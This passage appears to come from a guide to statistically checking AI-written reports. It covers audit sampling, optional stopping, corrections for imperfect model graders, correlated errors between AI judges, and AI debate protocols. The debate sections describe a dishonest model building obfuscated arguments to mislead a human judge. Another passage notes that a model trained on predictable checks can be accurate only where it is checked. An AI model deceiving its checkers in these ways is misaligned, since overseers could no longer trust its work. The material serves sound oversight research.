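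In *monetary-unit sampling*, an auditor selects items with probability proportional to their value. The Office of Thrift Supervision's *Examination Handbook* (2010), which the OCC has since replaced, explains how to do this by hand. The examiner starts at a random point in a list of loans and keeps a running total of their amounts. Each time the total grows by a fixed interval, she selects the loan that brought it to that point. With an interval of $20,000, she is certain to select any loan of $20,000 or more, while a $2,000 loan has a one in ten chance.

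An evaluator can replace the dollars with a weight, such as one plus the number of other units that depend on a claim. If the weights add up to 3,000 and she uses an interval of 50, she makes 60 selections. If all of them are right, at most roughly 4.9% of the total weight belongs to wrong claims. This method assumes that the weights are sensible. An evaluator will seldom select a claim whose importance she has underrated, just as an auditor will seldom select a loan that the bank has recorded at a tenth of its true value.

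### Accepting or returning a whole output

Factories have long used *acceptance sampling* to decide whether to keep a delivery of parts. An inspector checks n parts and accepts the whole lot if no more than c are defective. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the purpose is to decide whether the lot is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality.

Such a plan can accept a bad lot or return a good one. An evaluator who checks 59 claims and accepts the report only if all are correct will accept a report with a 5% error rate only about one time in 20. But she will also return a report with a 1% error rate about 45% of the time. Checking a larger sample and allowing a few errors makes her less likely to return a good report, but the sample she needs grows quickly as good and bad lots get closer in quality. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on these methods, gives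 the example of an inspector who wants to separate lots with 5% defective parts from lots with 15%. She checks 51 parts out of 500 and allows five defects. To separate 5% from 8%, she has to check 226.

The chapter also covers *rectifying inspection*, which carries over easily to reports. The inspector takes a lot of 2,000 items and checks 50. If at most two are wrong, she corrects those and accepts the lot. Otherwise she checks all 2,000 and corrects every error. Whatever the quality of the incoming lots, the average *residual error rate*, the share of items still wrong after checking and correction, is at most about 2.7%. The average number of items she checks rises with the error rate, from 77 when 1% are wrong to about 1,560 when 8% are.

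The 2.7% is an average over many lots. A report with 160 wrong claims would still pass the first 50 checks about 23% of the time, and nearly all of its errors would stay in. The calculation also assumes a steady stream of lots from a process that doesn't change much. A company that receives a thousand similar reports a month from one AI system comes close to meeting this assumption, at least until someone updates the model, but a client who orders a single report does not.

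### Stopping early

An evaluator who plans 299 checks may think it wasteful to finish them if the first 20 turn up either no errors or ten errors. Stopping early to reject the report is fairly harmless, because she makes no promise about a report she sends back. But if she keeps looking at the results and stops as soon as they are good enough to accept, she weakens her guarantee.

Suppose a reviewer wants 95% confidence that a report's error rate is below 5%. She knows that 59 checks with no errors would be enough, but she finds one error. One error in 93 checks gives the same bound, so she checks 34 more. If she finds a second error, she continues to 124 checks, where two errors give the same bound. Each stopping point would be valid if she had planned that one alone, but together they give a bad report several chances to pass. If the true error rate is 5%, the probability that she accepts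 the report is 4.8% at the first stopping point, 7.5% by the second and 9.3% by the third. Her actual risk of accepting a bad report is then nearly double the 5% she states, and it keeps rising if she continues this way.

She can avoid this by deciding in advance how to divide the 5% risk among the looks. For example, she could check 72 claims and accept the report if all are right. If exactly one is wrong, she checks 26 more and accepts if all of those are right. Otherwise she rejects it. Because she starts with 72 checks instead of 59, a report with a 5% error rate still has just under a 5% chance of passing, even with the second look. A report with a 1% error rate passes 76% of the time, compared with 55% if she checked 59 claims and required all of them to be right.

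Factories use two-stage plans to save inspections. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares a one-stage and a two-stage plan for a lot of 1,000 parts. In the one-stage plan, the inspector checks 134 parts and accepts the lot if she finds at most three defects. In the two-stage plan, she first checks 88 parts, accepts the lot if she finds at most one defect, and rejects it if she finds four or more. If she finds two or three, she checks another 88 and accepts the lot if she has found at most four in total. Both plans accept a lot with 5% defects about 8% of the time. With 1% defects, the two-stage plan takes about 106 checks on average.

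In a *risk-limiting audit*, election officials draw paper ballots at random until they have strong evidence that the announced winner won. If they never get it, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the maximum chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong result.

*RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) bases such audits on *confidence sequences*. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid at one sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each ballot, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. An auditor can therefore check the interval after every ballot and stop whenever she likes.

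The method of Waudby-Smith and colleagues works like a series of bets, and an evaluator can use a simple version of it. She starts with a score of 1 and checks claims at random, multiplying the score by 1.04 for each right claim and by 0.24 for each wrong one. She has to choose these multipliers beforehand. If 5% of the claims are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.04 + 0.05 × 0.24 = 1, so the bet is fair. With a higher error rate, the average is below 1. In both cases, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 to one in 20. She can therefore look at the score after every check and accept once it reaches 20. That takes 77 checks if all the checked claims are right, 114 if one is wrong and 152 if two are wrong. This version leaves out the original method's small adjustment for removing claims from the pool.

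The number of ballots an election audit must check depends on how close the result was. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) calculates that, with a 5% risk limit, a 1% sample of the ballots in the 2016 US presidential election would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the outcome in 42 states, if the reported margins were correct. Close contests need much larger samples. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) describes the contest for Tasmania's last seat, which depended on a margin of about 0.02% of the ballots. Auditors with a 5% risk limit would have had to inspect roughly 16,000 ballots by hand, even if they found no errors. The rule of three gives about the same answer, since 3/0.0002 is 15,000.

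Risk-limiting audits assume a trustworthy paper record and officials who are willing to count all of it, and most evaluators have neither. Experts may also disagree about a claim, whereas a hand count usually settles how a ballot was marked. An evaluator who runs out of time after 200 checks, with her score still at 6, can return the report or check the rest, but she has no guarantee if she accepts it anyway.

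### Drawing the sample after the output is final

The evaluator should draw her sample only after the AI system has finished and she has saved the output. Election auditors follow the same order. As *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) explains, the voting system first commits to its interpretation of every ballot, and the auditors then compare a random sample with the paper ballots. If someone could change the machine's records after the draw, they could correct only the records of the sampled ballots, and the audit would pass.

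This problem can arise with AI-written reports without any dishonesty. Suppose she finds three errors among 60 claims, and the AI system corrects them. All 60 claims are now right, but she can't count them as 60 clean checks, because the other 1,940 claims haven't changed and her best estimate is that about 97 of them are still wrong. If the system has also revised the rest of the report, she needs a new random sample from the new version.

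Evaluators also have to fix the rules before they draw the sample. OCC examiners may not change the confidence level or the error rate they are testing for once they have selected the items. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) explains the mathematical reason in a related setting. The guarantee comes from the probabilities of the random draw, which no longer apply if someone uses the results to choose what to certify. An evaluator who finds most of the errors in one chapter can't drop that chapter and claim a clean sample for the remainder, but she can make the chapter a separate stratum and draw a new sample.

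The sample must also be unpredictable to whoever produced the output. If the checker always picks the first 60 claims, a report with 60 correct claims at the front and errors in a third of the others will pass every time. This can happen without the producer intending it. If developers train an AI system on the results of such checks, they reward it for accuracy only in the opening pages. Asking the system to choose which claims to check has the same weakness.

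A spreadsheet's random number generator is good enough if the checker uses it after saving the AI system's output and the system can't see the numbers in advance. The OCC tells examiners to save the random numbers immediately as a PDF, because a spreadsheet generates new ones each time someone opens it. The PDF lets another person repeat the selection and shows that the checker didn't keep drawing until she got a convenient set.

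Random sampling can also help find omissions, if the sample comes from outside the report. The PCAOB's standard has auditors look for missing items this way. To find sales that a company never recorded, for example, an auditor can draw a sample from its shipping documents and look for each shipment in the accounts. The report's evaluator can likewise draw 60 passages at random from its sources, the company filings, and ask whether the report should have mentioned each one and, if so, whether it did.

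## Correcting for checkers who make mistakes

Sixty clean checks rule out an error rate above 4.9% only if the checker notices every wrong claim she reads. Checkers have a *detection rate*, the chance that they flag a unit that is wrong, and a *false-alarm rate*, the chance that they flag one that is right. A better sample doesn't correct for either, because a checker who misses an error still records the claim as right.

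### What missed errors do to a clean sample

Suppose the checker has a detection rate of 70% and never raises a false alarm. If a share p of the claims is wrong, she flags a randomly chosen claim with probability 0.7 × p. Sixty clean checks put a limit on that product:

0.7 × p ≤ 4.87%, so p ≤ 4.87% / 0.7 = 6.96%.

In the 2,000-claim report, that allows about 139 wrong claims, up from 97. The same division works when she finds errors. With one confirmed error in 60 checks, the bound rises from 7.7% to 11%.

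| Detection rate | Upper bound after 60 clean checks | Clean checks needed for a 5% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9% (97 claims) | 59 |
| 90% | 5.4% (108 claims) | 66 |
| 70% | 7.0% (139 claims) | 85 |
| 50% | 9.7% (195 claims) | 119 |
| 30% | 16.2% (325 claims) | 199 |

The correction should use the checker's average catch rate over the errors actually in the report. If she catches nearly every wrong date but few wrong inferences, she needs a separate rate for each severity class, or her bound on fatal errors will be too low.

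False alarms are easier to correct than missed errors. A checker who wrongly flags 5% of correct claims would raise at least one false alarm in about 95% of error-free reports with 60 claims. But she can recheck the claims she flagged and clear most of the false alarms. She has no such reason to recheck the claims she passed, so the errors she missed remain.

A reader who checks every step of a proof can still miss an error. If one of 2,000 steps is wrong, a reader who detects 70% of errors will miss it 30% of the time. Someone who gave the proof a 50% chance of being sound should raise that to only about 77% after such a reader finds no errors. If a second such reader, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, also finds none, the estimate should rise to about 92%.

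### From flags to an error rate

A model grader can check every claim, but an evaluator may not have time to review all its flags. She then knows only the share of claims it flagged, which includes false alarms and leaves out the errors the grader missed.

Let r be the share of flagged claims, d the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the true error rate. Wrong claims produce flags at rate d and right claims at rate f, so

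r = d × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (d − f) × p.

Solving for p gives

p = (r − f) / (d − f).

If the grader flags 12% of the claims, detects 70% of errors and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the error rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05), or about 10.8%. At that rate, 1,000 claims would include about 108 wrong ones and 892 right ones. The wrong ones would produce about 75 flags and the right ones about 45, which adds up to the 12% flagged. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

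The share of claims flagged can be higher or lower than the true error rate. With these two rates, false alarms and missed errors cancel out when 14.3% of claims are wrong. If fewer are wrong, as here, the share flagged is too high. If more are wrong, it is too low, so a checker would flag only 31% of the claims in a report where 40% are wrong.

The formula can give a negative number if the grader flags fewer claims than its false-alarm rate predicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, used a model to decide whether two review comments made the same point. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 unrelated pairs (3.2%), so the study set the corrected figure to zero wherever the model matched less than 3.2% of pairs.

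### When the two rates are uncertain

Someone has to measure d and f, usually by running the grader on units that experts have already judged. These measurements carry their own sampling error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include it in the variance of the corrected estimate, which in the notation used here is

[r(1 − r)/n + p² × d(1 − d)/w + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/v] / (d − f)².

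The grader checked n new units, and experts supplied w units known to be wrong and v known to be right.

Suppose the grader flagged 120 of 1,000 claims. If the evaluator knew the grader's detection and false-alarm rates exactly, the 95% interval around the corrected estimate of 10.8% would run from 7.7% to 13.9%. If she estimated the rates from 100 wrong claims, of which the grader flagged 70, and 100 right ones, of which it flagged 5, the interval would run from 4.0% to 17.6%. About three quarters of the variance would then come from the false-alarm rate, because nearly nine claims in ten are right and a small error in that rate affects all of them. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the expert labels, she would use about 50 wrong claims and 150 right ones, which would narrow the interval to between 4.7% and 16.8% with the same 200 labels.

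The correction also divides by the gap d − f, so it becomes unstable when the grader can barely tell correct work from incorrect work. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this gap for models that marked exam answers. Mistral Large had a gap of 0.382 on biology answers by Qwen 2.5, but only 0.094 on those by Gemma 3. A two-point error in the share of flags moves the estimate by about three points with the worked example's gap of 0.65, and by about 21 points with a gap of 0.094.

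Those two numbers also show the risk of measuring a grader once and reusing the result. Lee and colleagues prove that the correction still works when the share of errors in the reports changes, so an evaluator can apply rates measured on a poor batch of reports to a good one. The proof assumes that the grader catches errors and raises false alarms at the same rates on both batches, but the rates of Fiedler's judges depended on whose answers they marked. In one comparison that reused a single set of rates, the corrected result ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence. Rates can also differ within one set of outputs, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lets them vary between groups. An evaluator should therefore calibrate the grader on claims from the same system and kind of report that she is evaluating.

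### Letting a model grade everything and experts grade a sample

In *prediction-powered inference*, a model grader scores every unit and experts check a random sample of them. Comparing the two on that sample gives an estimate of the model's average error, so d and f don't need to be estimated separately. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) proposes this two-stage grading for companies that want to evaluate hundreds of AI outputs but can pay experts to grade only tens of them.

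The estimate of the error rate is

p = e + λ × (M − m),

where e is the share of the sample that experts found wrong, m the share of the sample that the model flagged, and M the share that the model flagged in the whole output. The weight λ controls how much the model's scores count. At λ = 0 the evaluator uses only the experts, and λ = 1 gives the original version of the method.

Suppose the model flags 260 of the 2,000 claims, or 13%. Experts check 200 of the 2,000 at random and find 22 wrong, or 11%. The model had flagged 24 of those 200, or 12%, of which 15 were wrong and 9 were right. Because the model flagged a smaller share of the sample than of the whole report, the estimate rises to 11% + (13% − 12%) = 12%.

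Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the best weight for yes-or-no verdicts is essentially the share of flagged claims that are wrong minus the share of unflagged claims that are wrong. Here that is 15/24 − 7/176, or 0.585.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only (λ = 0) | 11.0% | 6.7% to 15.3% |
| Original version (λ = 1) | 12.0% | 8.1% to 15.9% |
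| Best weight (λ = 0.585) | 11.6% | 8.1% to 15.0% |

With the best weight, 200 expert checks are equivalent to about 317 without the model. At five minutes a claim, using the model saves almost ten hours of expert time.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the share of expert labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the model's scores and the experts', provided the model grades far more units than the experts do. They derived this for comparisons between translation systems, but the same algebra holds for an error rate. Here the correlation is 0.61, so the saving would be roughly 37% of the expert labels.

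The grader saves fewer expert labels when errors are rare. If only 2% of the claims were wrong, a grader with the same detection and false-alarm rates would save about 14% of the labels. The original version of the method, with λ = 1, would need nearly three times as many labels as using no model, because false alarms would far outnumber errors. With the best value of λ, the method is no worse than experts alone, though an evaluator has to estimate that value from her sample.

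In practice the saving can disappear. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two AI answers. They used human votes for a tenth of the comparisons, 41 to 49 votes per pair of models, and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the best-weight method. The ordinary formula would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide from the human votes alone. The judges added nothing because they were too close to guessing, with detection rates only 0.14 to 0.46 above their false-alarm rates.

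Lee and colleagues reached a similar result with seven judges on the same website. None was good enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat using the same human labels to grade the answers directly. By their formula, a judge equally reliable on right and wrong answers must be correct at least 85% of the time for the correction to do better, even in the most favourable case. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

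Two-stage grading also assumes the experts make no mistakes. If they catch only 70% of errors, the 11.6% is the rate at which they would flag claims, and the true error rate is nearer 16.5%. The intervals also rely on a normal approximation, which fails when the experts find only one or two errors. In that case, the exact bounds from a plain random sample are safer. Stopping when the estimate looks good enough also invalidates the guarantee here. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that stay valid when checking stops this way.

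### Measuring a checker's detection rate

The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to plant errors. An evaluator makes some correct claims wrong in a copy of the report, then counts how many of them the checker finds. Ali and colleagues define their "reviewer catch rate" this way because they regard the human reviewer as one more part of the system to test.

If a checker finds 14 of 20 planted errors, her estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of 46% to 88%. The evaluator can include that uncertainty in the upper bound on the report's error rate by allowing a 2.5% risk for the detection rate and another 2.5% for the check of the report. After 60 clean checks, the bound is then 13%, almost double the 7% obtained by treating the 70% as exact. If the checker had found 70 of 100 planted errors, the bound would be 9.9%.

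Planted errors have to resemble real ones. A changed digit is easy to plant and easy to find, while an unjustified assumption is hard to plant and hard to find, so using only errors that are easy to plant makes the checker look better than she is. It's better to plant real errors taken from the same system's earlier reports. The checker shouldn't know how many there are, because expecting few errors can make a checker skip units, as happened with Lijo's AI reviewer.

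Two checkers who work separately can measure each other without any planted errors. Suppose both read the same 300 claims. Ana finds 24 errors, Ben finds 20, and 16 errors appear on both lists. Ben's 20 errors are a test for Ana, who found 16 of them, so her detection rate is about 80%. Ben found 16 of Ana's 24, or about 67%. If Ana's 24 errors are 80% of the total, there are 30 errors altogether. The general formula is

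total errors = (Ana's errors × Ben's errors) / errors found by both.

Together they found 28 different errors, so about two remain. Ecologists call this method *capture–recapture*. According to Webster and Kemp's *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), Petersen devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord, and it applies to any search by two or more people.

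The estimate is unstable when the lists barely overlap. If the checkers find six and five errors with two in common, the formula gives 15 in total. With one in common, it gives 30. Webster and Kemp found that widely used versions of the formula often give totals that are too small, and that some published estimates were substantially wrong. Each checker also has to record which errors she found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops estimates for inspectors who report only their own totals, but knowing which errors they found in common makes the result more precise.

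Before applying the formula, someone must settle which flags are real errors. Ali and colleagues propose a protocol in which at least two graders work without knowing who produced the output, and a third settles their disagreements. To measure detection rates, the third grader should also review claims that both graders flagged, since both may be wrong. This *adjudication* also gives the false-alarm rate. If Ana flagged 34 claims and the adjudicator confirmed 24, she raised 10 false alarms among about 270 correct claims, a rate of 3.7%.

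### Checkers with the same blind spots

Capture–recapture assumes that an error Ana misses is no harder for Ben to find than any other. Suppose the 300 claims contain 40 errors, of which 15 depend on a technical convention that neither checker knows. Each finds 20 of the other 25, with 16 in common. The formula estimates 20 × 20/16 = 25 errors in total, which implies that each checker found 80% of them and that one is left to find. In fact, each found 50%, and 16 errors remain.

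Capture–recapture underestimates the total number of errors when checkers tend to miss the same ones. If they specialise in different kinds of error, their lists overlap less and the estimate is too high. When both checkers have similar training, it is sensible to treat the estimate as a minimum.

AI models are especially likely to share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors coincide more when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or use the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

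Forecasting differs from checking, but correlated errors would matter in checking too. Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 9% of the time. That rises to about 13% with a correlation of 0.2, and about 25% with a correlation of 0.77. A second model that similar to the first would catch only about a sixth of the errors the first one missed.

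Adding more models doesn't solve the problem if they tend to make the same errors. By the design-effect formula used for clustered claims, 32 judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are worth about three independent judges, and at 0.77 only 1.3. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) describes this loss in large panels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that more accurate judges' errors aren't necessarily more independent, and it proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges that tend to err together. Changing the type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automatic judge and found that the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The language models also repeated nearly all the confident errors of one judge of the other kind.

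The same problem can arise in the calibration set. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested its judge of code quality on 54 directories of code, but people had scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated to those scores labelled the other 39, and all the models came from one family. High agreement in such a test partly reflects how similar the models are.

An evaluator can look for shared blind spots by giving a random sample of the claims that both checkers passed to someone with different training and much more time. If that person finds errors in 5 of 100 claims, the capture–recapture total is far too low. Experts in two-stage grading should also work without seeing the model's flags. If an expert accepts a claim because the model didn't flag it, the expert repeats any mistake the model made, and the correction can't detect it.

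### Model grades and human grades on exams

Some of the largest recent comparisons between model and human graders come from exams. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, used GPT-4.1-mini to transcribe and grade handwritten calculus answers at the University of California, Irvine. On 3,945 answers, the model's scores averaged 0.40 points lower than the teaching assistants', and 68% to 86% of its scores were within one point of theirs, depending on the quiz. More than twenty independent reviewers then examined the model's grading of 3,851 answers and judged 79.8% of its evaluations fully correct, 9.6% acceptable and 10.7% incorrect.

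The reviewers checked whole class sections and skipped others instead of sampling answers at random, so there is no statistical guarantee that the 10.7% holds for the rest. They also saw the model's grade before giving their own, which may have pulled their scores towards it. Besides misread handwriting, they found that the model penalised valid methods missing from its rubric and was too lenient with explanations that followed the familiar steps but contained incorrect reasoning.

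In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested model graders on a 35-point computer-vision exam taken by 570 students at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, where two people independently graded every student's work. The best model's score differed from the average of the two human grades by 1.64 points, while the two humans differed from each other by 2.61. That comparison favours the model, because averaging two grades cancels some of their noise. In a fairer test that treated the model as a third grader, three of the six best setups still did better than a human grader.

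A small change to the instructions could undo this. When Habibullah and colleagues added a short preamble telling the model to be harsh and never give partial credit for work that didn't run, 14 of 17 openly available models became unusable as graders, and three awarded almost everyone zero. On a second exam, with 1,038 students, the same preamble improved seven of the 17, because they had been marking too generously. A detection rate therefore applies only to a particular model, prompt and task, and the evaluator has to measure it again if she edits the prompt.

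These exams are easier to grade than a long report. The graders had a model solution and a marking scheme, and at the Saudi university the model saw one question at a time. It didn't have to find the evidence, follow an assumption across forty pages or notice that a section was missing. Checkers of long work probably have lower detection rates than these exam graders, and they could well be more lenient towards plausible but wrong reasoning.

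The expert check of heart-guideline claims is closer to checking a long report, and it did use random sampling. But it didn't sample the claims that the automatic checker rejected, so it can't be used to estimate that checker's detection rate or false-alarm rate.

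## Asking for outputs that are cheaper to check

The evaluator can also ask for an output in a form that is easier to check. In the brief with nine figures, she spends much of her time finding each figure in the filings. An AI system that gives the page and line for each figure saves her the search. She still has to compare the numbers, but she will spot an invented reference as soon as she opens the page.

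A *certificate* is extra material that makes an answer quicker to check. The factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 isn't prime, and a Lean proof is a certificate that a program can check. For a few kinds of output, mathematicians know how to check answers with far less work than certificates like these require.

### Checking a matrix product

The product of two matrices (tables of numbers) with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries. Computing each entry by the schoolbook method takes 1,000 multiplications, or a billion in total. Freivalds' algorithm tests a claimed product with about three million multiplications.

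Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and an AI system gives their product C as the matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last entry should be 50. The checker tosses a coin for each column to get a random list r of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C times r. If C is right, the two always match. Here are the four lists she could draw.

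| r | B × r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

She catches the error in two cases out of four. For any wrong product, she catches it at least half the time. If the entry in row i and column j is wrong, its error counts towards row i of the comparison when r has a one in position j and drops out when r has a zero there. Whatever the other coin tosses were, the row can match for at most one of those two equally likely values.

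If she repeats the test k times with fresh coin tosses, the chance of missing the error is at most 2^(−k). Twenty rounds bring it below one in a million. For the large matrices, those rounds take about 60 million multiplications, or 6% of the work of schoolbook multiplication. Faster multiplication methods exist, but none reduces the work to a fixed multiple of the number of entries, as this test does.

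A spot check does much worse. With the three million multiplications that one round takes, she could recompute 3,000 of the million entries, which would catch a single wrong entry 0.3% of the time. Freivalds' test does better because each number she compares depends on a whole row of the product. As with a random sample, she has to draw r after the producer has committed to C. A producer who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put any error in the second column without being caught.

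### Proofs that a checker can test in a few places

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem extends this idea from matrix products to proofs. According to Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, it covers any problem whose solutions a computer can verify in a reasonable time. The producer can encode such a solution so that a checker can test it by reading only three randomly chosen bits. A false claim fails the test with some fixed probability, however long the proof is, and repeating the test makes a miss as unlikely as the checker wants.

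The encoding spreads every error widely. Suppose the producer has to hand over ten numbers. Exactly one polynomial of degree nine or less takes those ten values at the points 1 to 10. The producer writes out this polynomial's values at 1,000 points instead of ten. Two different such polynomials agree at no more than nine points, so changing one of the ten numbers changes at least 991 of the 1,000 entries. A checker who can work out the right value at one random point will notice the change at least 99.1% of the time.

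In a probabilistically checkable proof, the producer also writes equations between such polynomials to express the requirement that every step follows from earlier ones. If one step is wrong, an equation fails at nearly every point. Other random tests check that the table contains the values of a polynomial, since a dishonest producer could write down anything.

An ordinary proof has no such redundancy. If step 1,204 of a 2,000-step proof is wrong, the other 1,999 steps can stay the same, so a checker who reads 60 random steps will probably miss the error. To encode the proof, the producer would first need exact rules for what counts as a valid step, which in practice means a formal proof. The encoded version would also be longer than the original and unreadable to people.

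The producer of a program can encode the claim that the program returned a given output for a given input. Cryptographers already prove such claims with related methods called SNARKs. But no one can encode the claim that a program does what its users need until someone writes a complete specification, because until then the claim has no exact rules.

Another obstacle for reports is that a person has to judge whether a source supports a claim. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors point out that the PCP theorem is false for calculations that depend on answers from a black box, such as a person. No equation connects what an expert would say about one source to the other answers, so if the producer misstates it, the checker can find out only by asking the expert.

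She may not need to ask about every source. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, designed checking methods for conclusions that stay the same if a small share of the judgments behind them is wrong. In the version that needs the fewest judgments, the number she has to obtain depends on that share and not on the length of the work. If a conclusion can survive 5% wrong judgments, she needs some multiple of 20, the same order of magnitude as the 59 clean checks in a random sample that rule out a 5% error rate. If the conclusion depends on every judgment, she has to check them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest building in redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. These results are theoretical and assume that someone has written the reasoning from the judgments to the conclusion as an exact calculation.

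### Two models and one disputed step

In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, a second AI model looks for errors, and a person judges only the point on which the two models disagree. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. One model writes the change, and the other claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a library (code written by someone else). The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the production system runs a different version. The person only has to look up which version is installed.

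This can greatly reduce how much a person has to read. Suppose one of a proof's 2,000 steps is wrong. The second model identifies which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After 11 rounds only one step is left, and the person judges it. If she checked steps at random instead, she would have to read 1,900 of them for a 95% chance of finding the error.

This works only if the second model can find the error and will point it out. Irving and his co-authors assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and that the models have unlimited computing power, which real models don't.

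Brown-Cohen and his co-authors removed that second assumption in their 2023 paper on *doubly-efficient debate*. One model writes out its whole chain of reasoning, and the other can stop it at any step to dispute that step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version for questions on which human judges vary, in which the first model states at each step how likely the next result is and the judge rules on the disputed probability.

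In one method, two AI models debate, and it has been proved that the honest one can win with only slightly more computing than solving the problem takes, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the work is, so a rater could assess a whole contract by reading a few sentences of it. The models must, however, be able to write out reasoning that a person could check in full, given enough time. The method is designed for training AI systems. Once a system is in use, people would trust its answer unless the other model objected, and no human would judge the dispute.

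### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020, Barnes raised a serious objection to debate, the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest model can build an argument that both models know is wrong, even though neither can find the mistake.

Suppose the dishonest model claims that 8,051 is prime. It supports this with three smaller claims: 8,051 has no factor between 2 and 30, none between 31 and 60, and none between 61 and 89, the largest number that needs checking. The other model finds the factor 83 by trial division and disputes the third claim.

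With the product of two primes that are hundreds of digits long in place of 8,051, both models can quickly tell that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. The honest model can only guess which range to dispute. The dishonest model splits that range into smaller ones, and the debate ends with a claim that one particular number isn't a factor. That claim is almost certainly true, so the judge sides with the dishonest model. Brown-Cohen et al. report that arguments of this kind also appeared unprompted in Barnes's experiments.

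Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem because the first model has to write out every step, but this can take a lot of work. For the software change, the model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

*Prover–estimator debate* is meant to avoid this weakness while keeping the debate short. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. A person judges the last subclaim. The prover earns points only if it got the direction right, in proportion to the estimator's error.

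Suppose the prover splits the possible factors of the huge number into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. The estimator knows that one claim is false but not which, so it gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know either, so it will probably pick a range that has no factor, where the estimator was off by only 0.1. If the prover splits that range into ten again in the next round, the error is at most 0.01, so it gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

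Brown-Cohen and his co-authors proved two guarantees. The first is that an honest prover can always come out ahead if it knows the answers to its own subclaims and its argument is *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong, for a modest number ρ. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. The majority would disappear only if at least 50 of those 200, a quarter, were wrong. The chance of that is at most 4 × ε, so ρ is 4.

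The second guarantee is that for any prover, some estimator can keep the prover from gaining by giving wrong answers, even if its argument is unstable and impossible to untangle. In the general case, the estimator's computation may grow with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover can only split its argument into a few pieces at a time.

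The method rejects a correct argument if every available way of splitting it is unstable. It also saves work only if ρ is much smaller than q. When all ten subclaims must be true, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 10ε, so ρ equals q. By this measure, the method suits a conclusion supported by many overlapping pieces of evidence, but it saves no work on a proof that needs every step. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the current authors found and fixed the error.

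### Training models to write for a weaker checker

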